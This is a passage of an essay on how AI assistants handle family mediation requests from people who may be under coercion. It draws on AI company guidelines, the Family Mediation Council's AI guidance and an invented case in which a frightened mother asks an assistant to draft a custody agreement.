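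These rules for the assistant come from the October 2025 version of the *Model Spec*, in which OpenAI said that its models did not yet fully follow the rules. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) list revisions in December 2025 and August 2026, which mainly concern teenagers, unsupported claims and the limits of what models can do.

Anthropic asks Claude to respect people's choices about their own lives even when they risk harming themselves, for example by doing something legal but very dangerous. A woman who gives in to a violent man also takes a risk, but he forces it on her, so this rule is not enough to decide her case. Claude should also pay attention to users' long-term wellbeing and never manipulate them. If someone's life is at risk, Claude must always give basic safety information or refer the user to emergency services, whatever the company that built the product says. Claude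 can decline a task without explaining why, but it must make clear that it is declining.

When Claude negotiates for one person, Anthropic wants it to be honest and considerate towards the other side without representing their interests. This would let an assistant help Claire prepare her case without arguing Daniel's, but it would also let an assistant help Daniel, and the assistant might not be able to tell from his request that Claire is afraid of him.

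The Family Mediation Council, which sets standards for family mediators in England and Wales, published its two-page *Guidance on the use of AI in Family Mediation* in February 2026. The guidance is for human mediators who use AI tools. Under it, they must always use their own judgement and check what the tools produce. They should consider safeguarding risks, whether they can keep information confidential, and whether a tool might make them look partial. They also need their clients' consent, and should recheck that a tool is suitable when its maker updates it.

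The Family Mediation Council's advice is sensible, but it does not mention domestic abuse. A wife who is afraid of her husband may consent to an AI tool transcribing the session only because he wants it. The Council also relies on a mediator to catch the tool's mistakes, but a parent who asks a chatbot for an agreement has no mediator.

### An invented case: a custody agreement to sign in the morning

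In this invented case, Ruth opens an AI assistant on the family laptop at ten at night and asks it to turn some notes into a final custody agreement for her and Owen to sign in the morning. Their eight-year-old son, Ben, would live with Owen and see Ruth every other weekend. She adds, "It's not what I wanted, but I'm scared to say no to him."

She may mean that Owen hits her, that he will sulk for a week, or that he will take her to court. Owen may have typed the message himself to see what the assistant would tell her.

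Suppose 1,000 people sent this message, 300 of them feared violence or threats, and 60 of those 300 had partners who read their chats. If the assistant just wrote the agreement, it would help up to 300 people write down terms they had accepted out of fear. If it replied with a warning about domestic abuse and a helpline number, 60 controlling partners would see that reply. If it first asked one ordinary question, the other 700 people would lose little by answering it.

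An open warning could put Ruth in danger. If Owen opens the laptop at breakfast and finds advice on how to leave a coercive partner, he will learn that she has talked about him and may be planning to go. He could take away the laptop, watch her more closely or attack her. Philosophers call this kind of harm "pathogenic vulnerability", a term that Xu and colleagues apply to AI systems that leave people more exposed by trying to protect them.

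A safer first reply would look dull to Owen and would not repeat what Ruth said about being scared. The assistant could write that parents often have separate lawyers check an agreement like this, and that they do not have to sign it by morning. It could then ask, "Is this chat just for you, or will you both be using it?", which is a natural question about a document that two people will sign.

This reply would score badly by Chang and colleagues' standard because it does not identify any behavior as controlling or tell Ruth that she is not to blame. Their standard works best when the woman is the only reader. Leaving those things out still has a drawback, since Ruth may close the laptop and never hear them from anyone.

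Her own sentence also stays in the chat history. She could delete the conversation, but if Owen checks the laptop regularly, a missing chat might make him suspicious too. If the assistant remembers earlier conversations, it should not mention her fear in a later one, because Owen may be the one typing.

If Ruth replies that the chat is private, the assistant still cannot be certain that it is, but it can ask what would happen if she told Owen she needed another week. If she says he would be cross and then get over it, the assistant could explain how courts decide where children live, and write the agreement if she still wanted it.

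If she says he would hurt her, the assistant should ask whether she and Ben are safe tonight and tell her that the violence is not her fault. It should explain how to reach a domestic abuse service, preferably from a phone Owen cannot check. It should also decline to write the final agreement and offer to help her list questions for a lawyer.

Ruth might answer that she needs the document to get through tomorrow. This argument is stronger when made to an assistant than to a mediator, because a mediator's involvement suggests that both parents agreed freely, whereas the assistant is working only for Ruth. If she were giving up her own money and had concluded that signing was the safest course, refusing her would be hard to justify.

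But this agreement would send Ben to live with a man she says is violent, so the assistant should still decline. It can tell her that a court can usually reconsider arrangements for a child. If she signs something tomorrow to stay safe, she should get legal advice as soon as she safely can.

The quiet approach would be wrong if Ruth wrote that Owen was outside the door with a knife. She would then need the emergency number in the first line, even if he might see it.

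### Whether guessing at weakness is paternalistic

Bush and Folger would probably object that the assistant has guessed that Ruth is weak and started to manage her. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), a study of a system that infers users' unstated motives, gives this objection some support. It warns that such systems risk becoming paternalistic, and that AI often sounds authoritative when making a subjective judgement. People may also feel uneasy about how much the system has inferred about them, especially if its conclusions are unflattering. Xu and colleagues add that labelling someone vulnerable gives a system an excuse to override her own account of what she needs.

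These are good reasons for an AI not to keep a hidden estimate of who is weak, but much weaker reasons not to ask Ruth a question. She wrote that she was scared to say no, and a transformative mediator hearing this would invite her to say more. The assistant can do the same without deciding that she is a victim. Xu and colleagues similarly recommend responding to the situation a person is in and dropping the assessment when that situation changes.

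An assistant that wrote the agreement without asking would also be guessing, because it would be assuming that Ruth could refuse when she had just said she was scared to.

The objection is stronger once Ruth has answered. Suppose she says in private that Owen has never threatened her and that "scared" was the wrong word. Without other signs of danger, the assistant should believe her and write the agreement, even though some frightened women would say the same. If it kept asking, she would learn that only one answer gets her the document, and next time she wouldn't mention being scared.
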